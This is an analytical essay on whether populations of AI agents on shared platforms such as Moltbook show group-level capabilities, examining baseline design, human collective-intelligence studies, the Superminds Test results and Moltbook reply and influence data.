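# Can populations of AI agents on shared platforms do what no single agent can?

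## What would count as a capability of the group

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) running in a loop with tools and some memory, so that it can take actions over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, open a file or run some code, then use the result to choose its next action. People increasingly put their agents on platforms where they meet other people's agents. The largest is probably Moltbook, a social network for agents. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hosts more than two million of them. These agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model a memory and a repeating cycle of browsing, posting and responding.

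Here, a population is any set of agents that can read or affect one another's output, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. A platform is the place where they do this, together with its rules for what to show, store, rank and reward. Those rules can matter as much as the agents. The same population may produce quite different results on a forum that pushes yesterday's posts out of view than on a leaderboard that keeps the best solution at the top for anyone to copy.

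Whether a population of this kind can do things that none of its agents can do depends heavily on what one counts as a capability of the group.

### Patterns, outputs and capabilities

A group-level capability is a measurable ability of an interacting population that exceeds what a stated set of non-interacting agents can do. This requires more than a group pattern or a group output. A group pattern is a habit that the population shares, such as all the agents on a forum drifting into using the same greeting. A group output is something the population produces, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem. Such a proof establishes that some agent in the population could produce it, but that agent may have ignored all the others.

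People often confuse group capabilities with social dynamics. In their survey *Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) define emergent collective intelligence as new abilities that arise from repeated interaction and that no single agent can achieve. That definition describes a capability, but most of what they report under the same heading for large populations is social dynamics, such as opinion polarisation and herding in a simulator with a million agents, or Moltbook agents setting up structures that resemble religions and republics. Such patterns may be important, and herding could do real damage, but a population can show them and still be unable to solve problems. Wang and colleagues add that task performance among the Moltbook agents remains fragile.

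### Better than the best member

Li and colleagues put the usual condition for collective intelligence into a formula. Let *x* be a task, let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the output of agent *i* working on it in isolation, and let *I* be the interaction structure, roughly who can read and answer whom. The group's output *g* then has to satisfy

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

where the maximum runs over all *n* agents. In words, the population interacting under structure *I* must do better than its best member alone. The condition requires only a common scale on which to score groups and individuals, and it assumes nothing about how the agents reason. It also makes clear why size cannot be enough. If *n* agents never read one another's output, Li and colleagues point out, they are equivalent to *n* independent agents, however capable each of them is.

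This is already a demanding test for human groups. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, a study of how groups make decisions, distinguishes weak synergy, in which a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, in which it does better than its best member. Human groups often struggle to achieve strong synergy, and sometimes they do worse than their average member.

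The formula has an important ambiguity, though. Suppose an agent either solves a problem or fails. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what agent *i* actually produced on problem *x*, the maximum counts as a success as soon as any agent succeeds, so a group can beat it only on problems that every member failed. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is agent *i*'s average performance, the maximum is only the success rate of the best agent in a single try. In practice, Li and colleagues use averages. Nobody can run two million agents separately, so they estimate the best member's performance from the scores of two leading models working alone. This shortcut is sensible, but it makes the formula a much weaker condition.

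### Fifty agents that never speak

To see how weak, imagine a problem that each agent solves with probability 0.05, or one time in twenty, and suppose that the agents' attempts are independent of one another. A given agent fails with probability 0.95. All of fifty agents fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, which is about 0.08. So the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The best member alone scores 5% and the population scores 92%, although no agent has read anything another agent wrote. The difference comes from making fifty attempts instead of one, so it is not evidence of a new group ability.

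The remedy is to compare the population with an independent pool of the same number of agents, who work without contact and whose answers the experimenter combines afterwards. The pool's success rate depends heavily on how the experimenter combines them. The figure of 92% assumes a verifier, a program that checks a submitted solution and returns a score, because the experimenter needs a way to pick the two or three right answers out of the fifty. Without one, the experimenter might choose an answer at random, which returns the success rate to 5%, or hold a vote, which can pick a wrong answer if many agents make the same mistake. It would be unfair to give the interacting group a verifier and the pool only a vote.

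The pool's score has to be measured by running the pool, because the agents' average success rate doesn't determine it. An average of 5% could mean that every agent solves the same one problem in twenty and fails the other nineteen, in which case fifty agents do no better than one.

A fair test also gives the group and the baseline the same budget, whether of computing, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), attempts or data. Fifty agents use about fifty times as much computing as one, so a single agent used as the baseline should get fifty attempts. With the same verifier and the same 5% chance each time, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The need to match budgets is easier to overlook when the baseline is a pool of isolated agents. Agents on a platform use some of their tokens to read each other's posts. If reading takes half of their tokens, the same budget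 would allow a hundred isolated attempts, which produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A group of fifty communicating agents that solved 95% of such problems would therefore beat a pool of fifty but lose to a pool of a hundred that used the same number of tokens.

Interaction can still help, for example when a problem has two steps and nobody can begin the second without the answer to the first. Suppose each attempt at either step succeeds with probability 0.05, each of fifty agents gets two attempts, and a verifier checks each step. An agent working alone finishes only if both of its attempts succeed, which has probability 0.0025, so the chance that at least one of the fifty finishes is about 12%. If the agents can instead post verified steps to a shared record, all fifty try step one, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.92. All fifty then try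 step two, with the same odds. The population therefore finishes with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, using the same hundred attempts as the fifty agents working alone.

This group beats an independent pool on equal terms because of the shared record. But a single agent could make those hundred attempts too. If it makes them one after another and remembers what it has solved, it finishes whenever at least two succeed, which happens about 96% of the time.

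| Arrangement | One-step problem | Two-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt per step | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 agents in isolation | 92% | 12% |
| 50 agents with a shared record | 92% | 85% |
| One agent with the whole budget (50 or 100 attempts) | 92% | 96% |

The population is still faster than the lone agent in that last comparison, because it needs two rounds of work where the lone agent may need a hundred. It may also do better when a task requires more than one agent can hold in memory. Whether the 85% counts as a capability of the group depends on which of these comparisons one cares about, so anyone making such a claim should state the baseline.

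### What research on human groups established

A study of people strongly influenced the idea that groups have abilities of their own. Individuals who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and a single statistical factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in their test scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. In the first of their two studies, with forty groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups and the next for only 18%. A group's score on the main factor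 had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it later played checkers against a computer.

The result drew attention because the members' own intelligence seemed to matter so little. Across the two studies, the factor correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with how well members read other people's emotions (0.26), and groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

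Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, so their result is not evidence of strong synergy. Every group in their sample could have done worse than its own best member without changing the factor. The result bears on whether interaction affects how good a group is, but not on whether the group is better than its members.

Even the narrower claim is in dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, gathered nineteen samples, including the two from Woolley's original paper. Researchers with no tie to Woolley and her co-authors had collected seven of them. All of the independent attempts to reproduce the factor failed in part or completely, while all of the affiliated ones succeeded. In the pooled data, the factor predicted performance on other tasks with a correlation of 0.26, against 0.06 for the average IQ of the members. This is the direction Woolley would expect,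 but about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Credé and Howardson had already reanalysed six samples and concluded that they do not support a general factor that explains much. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. A later and larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), reports strong support for the factor in 1,356 groups, and found that the way members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did.

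Part of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tasks. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of people on reasoning problems that have one correct answer. The members' intelligence correlated with that of the pair at 0.65, far above Woolley's figure. Some of that increase probably comes from measuring individuals and pairs with parallel versions of the same reasoning test. Still, researchers tend to test AI agents on problems with checkable answers, so this study is arguably the closer precedent, and it suggests that cooperating well will not get a group of weak members far. The pairs also outscored the average of their two members on every test, for example by 79.5% to 68.9% on a standard set of visual puzzles, but beating the average member shows only weak synergy.

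Other experiments come closer to the comparison that matters, between people who talk to each other and the same number of people who don't. Psychologists call those who don't talk a nominal group, which is the human equivalent of the independent pool. *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* recounts that people who brainstorm together typically produce fewer new solutions than an equal number working alone.

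In medical diagnosis, by contrast, conversation helped. Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer (2020), in *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question*, describe an experiment in which advanced medical students diagnosed simulated emergency patients, some alone and some in pairs. Students working alone were right 50% of the time, and pairs who talked were right 67.8% of the time. For comparison, the researchers randomly paired the solo students on paper a thousand times, each time taking the diagnosis of the more confident student in a pair. These simulated pairs were right 56.7% of the time, so conversation added about eleven points. Further simulations indicated that three students working separately would have outperformed a talking pair, so adding a third student might help more than having two students talk. Hautz and colleagues also warn that one cannot tell from a gap between talking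 and silent groups which feature of the conversation produced it. The same problem applies to agents.

The structure of the task may explain why talk helps with diagnosis and hurts brainstorming. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) measured the gains and losses from interaction and found that the balance depends on how complex the task is. They counted a task as more complex when it had more components and more dependencies among them. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the paper, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. The two-step problem above is similar, because sharing helps when one agent's result is another's starting point.

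### Why people expect it of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the most developed case for expecting group capability from AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that individually fall short of it but have complementary skills, rather than as the single system that most safety research assumes. Agents would pass each task to whichever of them has the right skill or tool, and break up tasks that none of them can handle whole. The network could then get around the limits of any one agent, such as how much text it can take in at once. The paper also argues that such networks are likely for economic reasons, because a top model is too expensive for most jobs,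 so cheaper specialists will multiply and somebody will connect them.

In their example, agent A takes on a financial report and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. They write that the network can do financial analysis, though no single member can.

That is true as described, and the network would pass the best-member test. But each of the four agents falls short largely because it lacks a tool that another one has. If one agent had the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, it is not clear what the other three would contribute. According to Wang and colleagues, a single OpenClaw agent already gathers information, uses tools and remembers. The example would be more persuasive if the division of labour still outperformed one agent with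 all the tools and the whole budget. Tomašev and colleagues could fairly answer that one agent will not always have access to all the tools, either because of cost or because different owners control different tools and data. They also say that their framework concerns future networks rather than present ones.

Their proposal for recognising a patchwork AGI is stricter than Li and colleagues' formula in one useful respect. The network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a broad range of fields, so a single spectacular result would not be enough.

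Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, similarly expect the next large advance in intelligence to come from societies of humans and agents, though their argument is more philosophical. They argue that intelligence has always been social. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge without rediscovering all of it, and writing and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense, in their view, the system was more intelligent than he was. They see an "embryonic" glimpse of the next advance in Moltbook.

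This argument draws on history and includes no test of any agent population. Its main evidence about AI concerns single models. Evans and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length produce something like an internal debate, in which several perspectives question and correct one another, and that strengthening this debate makes the answers more accurate. They take this as a sign that reasoning is social by nature. It could equally count against populations of agents. If one model can hold this debate by itself, the best member working alone gets some of the benefit of discussion, and a group of separate agents has less to add.

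Sceptics can add that copies of one model have the same training, and presumably much the same knowledge and blind spots. A conversation among them cannot supply a fact that none of them has, and it may make a shared mistake look like a consensus. On this view, a population of copies mostly provides more attempts at a task. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But the patchwork argument depends on complementary skills, and making agents more alike tends to reduce these. The sceptical view is also incomplete, because two copies that have read different files, or tried different approaches to the same problem, are no longer interchangeable, and each may have something to tell the other.

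These views are so far only expectations, but they lead to different predictions. If Tomašev and Evans are right, an interacting population should outperform an independent pool on the same budget. Its lead should be larger on tasks that break into dependent parts and among agents that have different tools or information. The lead should shrink under an isolation control, in which an experimenter cuts the channel between the agents and leaves everything else in place. If the sceptics are right, cutting the channel between copies of one model should make hardly any difference, and a population of two million should perform much like a very large number of separate attempts.

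## Moltbook under test: the Superminds experiment

Moltbook is an obvious place to test these predictions. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic groups called submolts while their human owners watch. Six weeks later, Meta agreed to buy it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) repeats the usual description of the site as Reddit for AI bots. By June the site counted about 2.9 million registered agents, but it had verified a human owner for only about 207,000 of them.

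The way agents take part in Moltbook affects how one should read any experiment on the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an owner installs Moltbook on an OpenClaw agent as an add-on written in plain text. The add-on tells the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes and work through it, which means looking at the feed and perhaps commenting on a post or writing one. Nobody pays or scores the agent for this. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the site's instruction files with what the agents did before and after each change. They found that agents carried out the steps of the checklist and mostly ignored advice in other files. For example, one of those files recommended upvoting, but upvoting became a step in the checklist only around 1 March, and 97.3% of the comments in their data have no upvotes.

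### Three tasks of decreasing difficulty

Li and colleagues published the Superminds Test in April 2026. They used accounts they controlled to post tasks with known answers on Moltbook, and recorded ordinary agents' replies without steering them. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, so that results on the easier ones might explain a failure on the hardest.

The hardest task used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that leading models could not reliably answer at the time. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. The planted accounts posted all 2,158 text-only questions word for word. Of these posts, 98.4% received no comments, and the other 35 received 111 in total.

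GPT-5 mini, a language model given the correct answer to each question, scored these comments in two ways. For the individual score, it judged each comment separately, and a question counted as solved if any one comment gave the right answer. For the joint score, it read the whole thread and judged whether the commenters had together reached the answer, even if no single comment contained all of it. The joint score could therefore reveal a group ability that the individual score would miss.

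The threads solved three questions (0.14%) by the joint score and four (0.19%) by the individual score. The team also gave the questions to two models working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it describes as the most capable and most frequently used models behind OpenClaw agents. GPT-5.2 solved 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15.7%.

GPT-5 mini sorted the comments by quality and classified 76.5% as superficial or irrelevant, a category that includes praise, vague encouragement and restatements of the question. Only four of the 111 comments contained correct reasoning.

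A thread that misses the answer might still contain a useful hint, so the team also measured helpfulness. It removed every comment that stated an answer, gave the rest of the thread to a separate model along with the question, and calculated

helpfulness = accuracy with the thread − accuracy without it

for nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one case this worked as hoped. Asked what shape results from a certain quadratic transformation of a sphere, GPT-5.1 first chose an ellipsoid. After reading a comment which pointed out that squaring the coordinates distorts shapes, it correctly chose "none of the above".

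The middle task required almost no reasoning. The team split up 103 school arithmetic problems, so that one planted account posted the question and others supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. A typical post asks for Ara's total basketball score over four years, and the comments give her 40 games a year and 21 points a game, so the answer is 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Ordinary agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts. The other ten attracted 17 comments, of which twelve attempted the problem and eleven were right.

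Nobody could have solved these problems from the post alone, so the eleven correct answers are good evidence that Moltbook agents can read and combine what other accounts have written. They are weaker evidence that groups can do what no single agent can, because the researchers had put all the facts on one page, and any single agent that read the page could do the sum.

The easiest task was a counting game. A planted account posted a starting number and a rule, such as counting in threes, and asked each agent to reply with the next number. Of the 50 posts, 35 received no reply. The other 15 drew 17 comments, of which six gave the correct next number, ten were off-topic or spam, and one had the wrong format.

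| Task | Posts | Posts with outside comments | Outside comments | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 111 | 3 threads by the joint score, 4 by the individual score |
| Facts scattered over comments | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 17 | 11 correct answers |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 17 | 6 correct numbers |

The researchers intended the counting game to show whether agents notice one another, since each new number depends on the one before. But with 17 comments spread over 15 posts, at least 13 of the posts must have had exactly one comment. Hardly any chain got far enough for one Moltbook agent to respond to another, and most of the replies, right or wrong, were to the planted post. The game therefore measured whether agents follow a simple instruction from a stranger. Six correct replies out of 17 is a poor result for following instructions too, but it is weak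 evidence about coordination.

### Thirty-five threads

Li and colleagues conclude that the society fails to outperform individual models, even when agents join in. The finding about cases where agents join in is based only on the 35 exam questions that drew comments. Of these, the threads solved three by the joint score and four by the individual score, while GPT-5.2 solved five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved seven.

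These numbers are too small to rank the threads, Claude and GPT-5.2. If a thread and Claude had the same chance of solving a question, a gap as wide as three against seven would still turn up about three times in ten. Comparing them question by question could give a more sensitive test, but even if Claude solved every question the threads solved and four more, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The gap between the threads and GPT-5.2 is one or two questions. The scoring also adds some noise, because GPT-5 mini judged the comments while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the two baselines.

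The baselines also have a problem, though it favours the team's conclusion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stand in for the best member, but the researchers ran both with extended reasoning switched off. In the team's own helpfulness data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher, solving 15 of the same 35 questions without any thread. The threads scored lower than Gemini by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. But Gemini can only stand in for the best member if some Moltbook agents run on it, and nobody knows how many do. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude.

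The joint score never exceeds the individual score, and the team concludes that the group adds nothing beyond what isolated commenters provide. But the commenters were not isolated, since each could read the comments above. The individual score is also a generous standard, because a judge who already knows the answer picks out the correct comment, and a real group would have to find it without that help. The two scores differ by only one question. Threads had about three comments each, most of them filler, so there was very little to build a joint solution from.

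The helpfulness results are weaker still. GPT-5.2 went from three correct answers without the thread to five with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from six to eight. But in the main comparison, the same models solved five and seven of the same 35 questions without seeing any thread. The two runs without the thread therefore differed by two questions for GPT-5.2, as much as its gain with the thread, and by one for Claude, half its gain. The paper does not explain this difference, which leaves the apparent benefit for these two models at between zero and two questions.

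The paper's summary of these results also doesn't match its figures. According to the caption, four models improved, four declined and one stayed the same. In the figures, three improved (by two or three questions each), five declined and one was unchanged. Across all nine models, 57 of 315 answers were correct without the threads and 54 with them. These totals give no sign that the threads helped, and the drop is too small to be a real sign of harm, given how much a score can move between runs.

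### What a silent audience shows

The firm result of the experiment is the silence. One can see how much it matters by splitting the joint score into two factors, the share of posts that drew comments and the share of those that the thread solved:

0.016 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0014

If every exam post had drawn comments as good as those on the 35, the threads would have solved about 8.6% of the questions. That is slightly more than GPT-5.2's score on the full set and a little over half of Claude's. The estimate is probably too high, because the 35 questions seem easier than the rest (GPT-5.2 did twice as well on them). Still, it means nearly all of the fiftyfold gap between Moltbook and GPT-5.2 comes from posts that nobody answered.

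The researchers examined ordinary Moltbook posts to see whether their own experiment's design explained why nobody answered. They found that the threads were shallow and the replies poor, but the missing control is the share of ordinary posts that get any reply. The posts came from an earlier study by the same laboratory, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), and 81% of them had at least one comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 94.6% for an early sample.

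Those figures come from the site's busiest weeks for conversation, and they fell quickly. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval between an agent's visits from a few hours to thirty minutes. Posts then increased faster than comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with a comment dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%. Over the whole period from 27 January to 9 March it was 40.4%. The exam posts did far worse by any of these measures. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) finds an average of 5.13 comments per post over sixty days, while the exam questions averaged 0.05.

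The counting posts had a 30% reply rate, close to the platform's rate after the February change. It was also close to the rate in an earlier probe by Li and colleagues, who posted 45 messages as a newcomer asking which accounts to follow or which posts to read, and got comments on 15. So even for a trivial game, 70% of posts going unanswered may be roughly what any unknown account could expect. Only the exam questions, and to a lesser extent the arithmetic problems, went unanswered much more often than that.

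Difficulty is one possible reason, but agents may also never have seen the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma, the site's reputation score, predicted engagement better than anything else they measured, and that newcomers with no karma were largely invisible. Posts of ten words or fewer got a response 16.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for posts of more than five hundred words. From 25 February, a new post stayed hidden until its author solved a small mathematical puzzle, and in the following week 66.8% of posts were still hidden. An exam question posted after that date might have had no audience unless the planted account solved the puzzle. Comparing the exam questions with ordinary posts of similar length, from the same accounts in the same week, would have separated these explanations from a lack of ability or interest.

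Even if agents saw the questions, they had no particular reason to answer them. Under the checklist, they were to look at the feed and perhaps comment, and a word of praise met that instruction as well as a proof would. By contrast, Li and colleagues watched a scheme for minting crypto tokens spread through thousands of posts, and inferred that large-scale coordination can arise quickly when an action on the platform is tied directly to an incentive. That episode is evidence that agents respond to incentives more than it is evidence of their ability, since copying a minting command solves no problem and some owners may have told their agents to do it.

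*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) makes the same argument from cases in which agents did coordinate. It compares Moltbook with that year's incidents involving autonomous agents, and argues that the agents in those incidents coordinated because they had a hard task, a constraint and a real stake in the outcome, none of which the agents on Moltbook had. The contrast is suggestive, but the two settings also differ in many other ways, including the models and tools involved. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, favour another explanation, that the problem is how the agents are connected rather than how capable they are.

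The Superminds paper has a serious answer to these objections. It asks whether collective intelligence emerges spontaneously from scale, and in a population where hardly anyone replies, such intelligence has not emerged, whatever the members could do if asked properly. The paper treats noticing and responding to others as the lowest layer of collective intelligence, on which the higher layers depend. On this view, agents that solve eleven out of twelve arithmetic problems but ignore nine posts in ten have abilities that their society does not use. Research on people gives some support to counting poor participation as a failure of the group. In Woolley's experiments, a group's performance depended partly on who spoke and how much.

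This defence works for a claim about Moltbook as a whole, meaning the agents together with their instructions, the feed and the voting. Someone who posts a hard question there should not expect two million agents to solve it. The defence works less well for a claim about what populations of agents can do. Woolley's groups all knew they had a task and had gathered to do it. On Moltbook, participation depends heavily on a text file that the site's operators can quickly rewrite. When they capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, first-day activity fell by 88%. When they told agents not to post just because time had passed, the number of posts roughly halved. Adding one more line to the agents' checklist might produce the missing ability, so its absence on Moltbook is weak evidence of a limit on agent societies.

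One more line may not be enough, however. The checklist of early March made replying to activity on their own posts the agents' first priority, but over the next four days they were no more likely to appear in their own threads (12.7% of threads, against 13.1% before). Four days is a short time, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents would start solving problems together as soon as that instruction was added to a file.

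The silence also weakens the experiment as a test of scale. The figure of two million agents is the number of registered accounts. In data from their laboratory's earlier study, Li and colleagues found that 18,285 accounts had written a comment by 8 February, and that 8,420 agents gave or received comments that day. So probably thousands or tens of thousands of agents could have answered an exam question. That is still far more than in any laboratory group, and a few dozen willing experts would have been enough. But 35 posts drew about three comments each, so the groups tested had only a handful of members.

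### No rerun, but better designs

Both baseline models are now out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released considerably stronger ones. It is hard to guess how newer models would change the result. Agents running on them would presumably solve more of the exam questions they attempted, but so would the best agent working alone, and the experiment measures whether the group does better than that agent. Greater ability would not by itself give agents a reason to reply. If they did reply to the exam questions as often as agents reply to ordinary posts, the experiment would produce several hundred threads instead of 35, and the comparison between group and individual would begin to be meaningful.

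Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and a repeat on Moltbook would now reach a smaller audience. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that activity settled into a slow decline after the first few weeks, while the weekly number of new agents fell to less than a hundredth of its peak. A more informative version would put the same questions to the same OpenClaw agents in private and in public, with instructions to answer in both cases. The private answers would provide the isolation control that the original lacked, because it tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an exam prompt rather than Moltbook's agents working alone.

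Two later studies move in this direction, though on simulated platforms. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) places tasks in a social feed and gives the announcement some likes so that it competes with other posts for attention. Every agent, including those that say nothing in public, gives its answer privately before and after discussion, so silence no longer counts as failure. In one task, the agents choose between two candidates. They all know the same eight facts, which favour the weaker candidate, and each also knows a few of the facts that would reveal the better one. The group can reliably find the right choice only if its members share what they know.

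Another task in the same study asks for numerical estimates, and here the scoring can separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of averaging. If one measures errors as squared distances, then

error of the average guess = average individual error − diversity of the guesses

where diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. The identity explains how a conversation can improve every member and still leave the group no better. If discussion makes the individual guesses more accurate but also makes them more alike, the two changes can cancel out.

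*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) goes further by holding fixed both the task and each agent's first independent answer. The experimenters then vary what the agents can see, which agents have more influence and how reputation works. Each version of a group starts with the same knowledge and the same mistakes, so any difference in the outcome comes from how the agents interacted or from randomness in the models' replies.

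## What Moltbook's records show: thin conversation and hidden humans

Most of the questions planted in the Superminds experiment went unanswered. That reveals little about how Moltbook's agents interact the rest of the time, and any group ability would have to come from those interactions. Several research teams have downloaded millions of the site's public posts and comments. Their conclusions differ so widely that *The Crowd in the Machine* calls the literature "divided against itself". Part of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things.

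### Posts get comments, but comments get no answers

Lu and colleagues give the bleakest figure, reporting that 93.5% of Moltbook posts receive no reply. The other datasets look very different.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts with at least one comment |
|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 27 to 31 January | 94.6% |
| Li and colleagues | to 8 February | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | 40.4% |
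| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | to 6 October | 44% |
| Lu and colleagues | January to March | 6.5% |

The figures in the first four rows differ mostly because they cover different periods, and the number of posts soon grew faster than the number of comments. Timing cannot explain the last row. If only 6.5% of the 2.36 million posts in Lu's data had comments, about 154,000 threads would have at least one, but Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 519,297 such threads by 9 March.

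Most likely, the figure describes comments rather than posts. David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and 6.5% received at least one, the same two percentages Lu gives. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports a similar result over a much longer period. Of 11.25 million comments, 93.4% respond directly to a post and only 6.6% to another comment.

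Agents comment on posts but rarely reply to comments. In the 34,730 threads that *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examines, a post gets 5.57 direct replies on average, a comment on the post gets 0.153, and a reply to that comment gets 0.008. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 91.4% of authors never comment under their own posts.

Moltbook posts averaged 5.13 comments over sixty days, but that average overstates how lively the site is. About 0.16% of posts received 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a few bots. Without those posts, the average drops to about 2.4.

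Some nesting in long threads is expected even on a site where fourteen comments in fifteen go unanswered, because long threads have more chances to branch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* finds that, among discussions with at least 25 comments, the typical thread reaches three levels of reply and only 13.2% are completely flat. This seems to contradict the low reply rate, but if every comment has a 6.5% chance of getting an answer, a thread of 25 comments stays flat with probability 0.935²⁵, or about 19%.

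The comments also have little to do with the posts above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a 3.2% overlap in vocabulary between a comment and its post, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. A short comment on a long post scores low even if it is entirely relevant, so this figure overstates the mismatch. But Holtz got 4.1% for pairs of messages sampled from the whole site. The two teams may have processed the text differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a comment resembles its own post more than it resembles any other message.

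### Whether contact changes an agent

Even a brief comment could influence whoever reads it. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li and colleagues looked for such influence in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings, and measured how the lists changed over time.

Across the site, the average of each day's posts shifted for the first few days and then hardly changed, while individual posts remained as different from one another as before. The team describes this as a stable centre with a diverse periphery. But this pattern can arise without agents influencing each other. The average of tens of thousands of posts will be steady whenever the mix of topics is, and agents with fixed instructions could produce a steady mix without reading anything.

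The tests on individual agents are more informative. One examined whether agents adjusted their posts in response to votes. The team divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts, picked out the best- and worst-rated posts in each block, and checked whether the next block moved towards the best-rated posts and away from the worst-rated ones. As a control, it repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled votes. There was no visible difference between the results with real votes and those with shuffled votes.

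The other test concerned contact. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the team compared its next twenty posts with its previous twenty:

influence = similarity of later posts to the target − similarity of earlier posts to the target

A positive number would mean the agent had moved towards what it had read. The results centred on zero and looked much like those for random same-day posts the agent had not commented on.

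On the other side, *The Moltbook Files* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that agents shift their content towards patterns that attract upvotes. Li and colleagues had less than two weeks of data, and a single comment is a small influence that would be hard to detect in twenty later posts. They also removed posts that appeared more than a thousand times without variation. Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1% of everything on the site. Removing the duplicates was right if scripts produced them, but if some agents picked the templates up from other agents, the cleaning removed the most obvious cases of influence.

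More importantly for the question of group ability, these tests measure only what agents write about. An agent could fix a bug using a stranger's post and keep posting about its usual subjects. The few agents that answered the Superminds arithmetic problems used facts from other accounts' comments. So the study is good evidence that Moltbook did not reshape its members in its first two weeks, but weak evidence that they could not use each other's information.

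The team ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other well-attended agents, and the top-ranked agents kept changing. The team also asked agents to recommend users and posts. Fifteen of these requests drew comments, but only five drew the name of a user or a post, and only one drew valid names. If agents cannot point one another to good work, a useful post probably helps only those who see it while it is fresh, which would limit how much knowledge the group could accumulate.

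### A familiar crowd

As a whole, Moltbook looks a lot like a human forum. In the October 2026 version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues analyse 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by about 185,000 agents. They exclude the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments.

In what remained, a few posts attracted huge discussions and most attracted very little. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Researchers had found similar patterns among people on Reddit and Twitter. Upvotes differed from the human pattern. On Reddit, they grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so ten times as many comments bring only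 about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations, including downvotes and the author's reputation, but none accounted for the difference.

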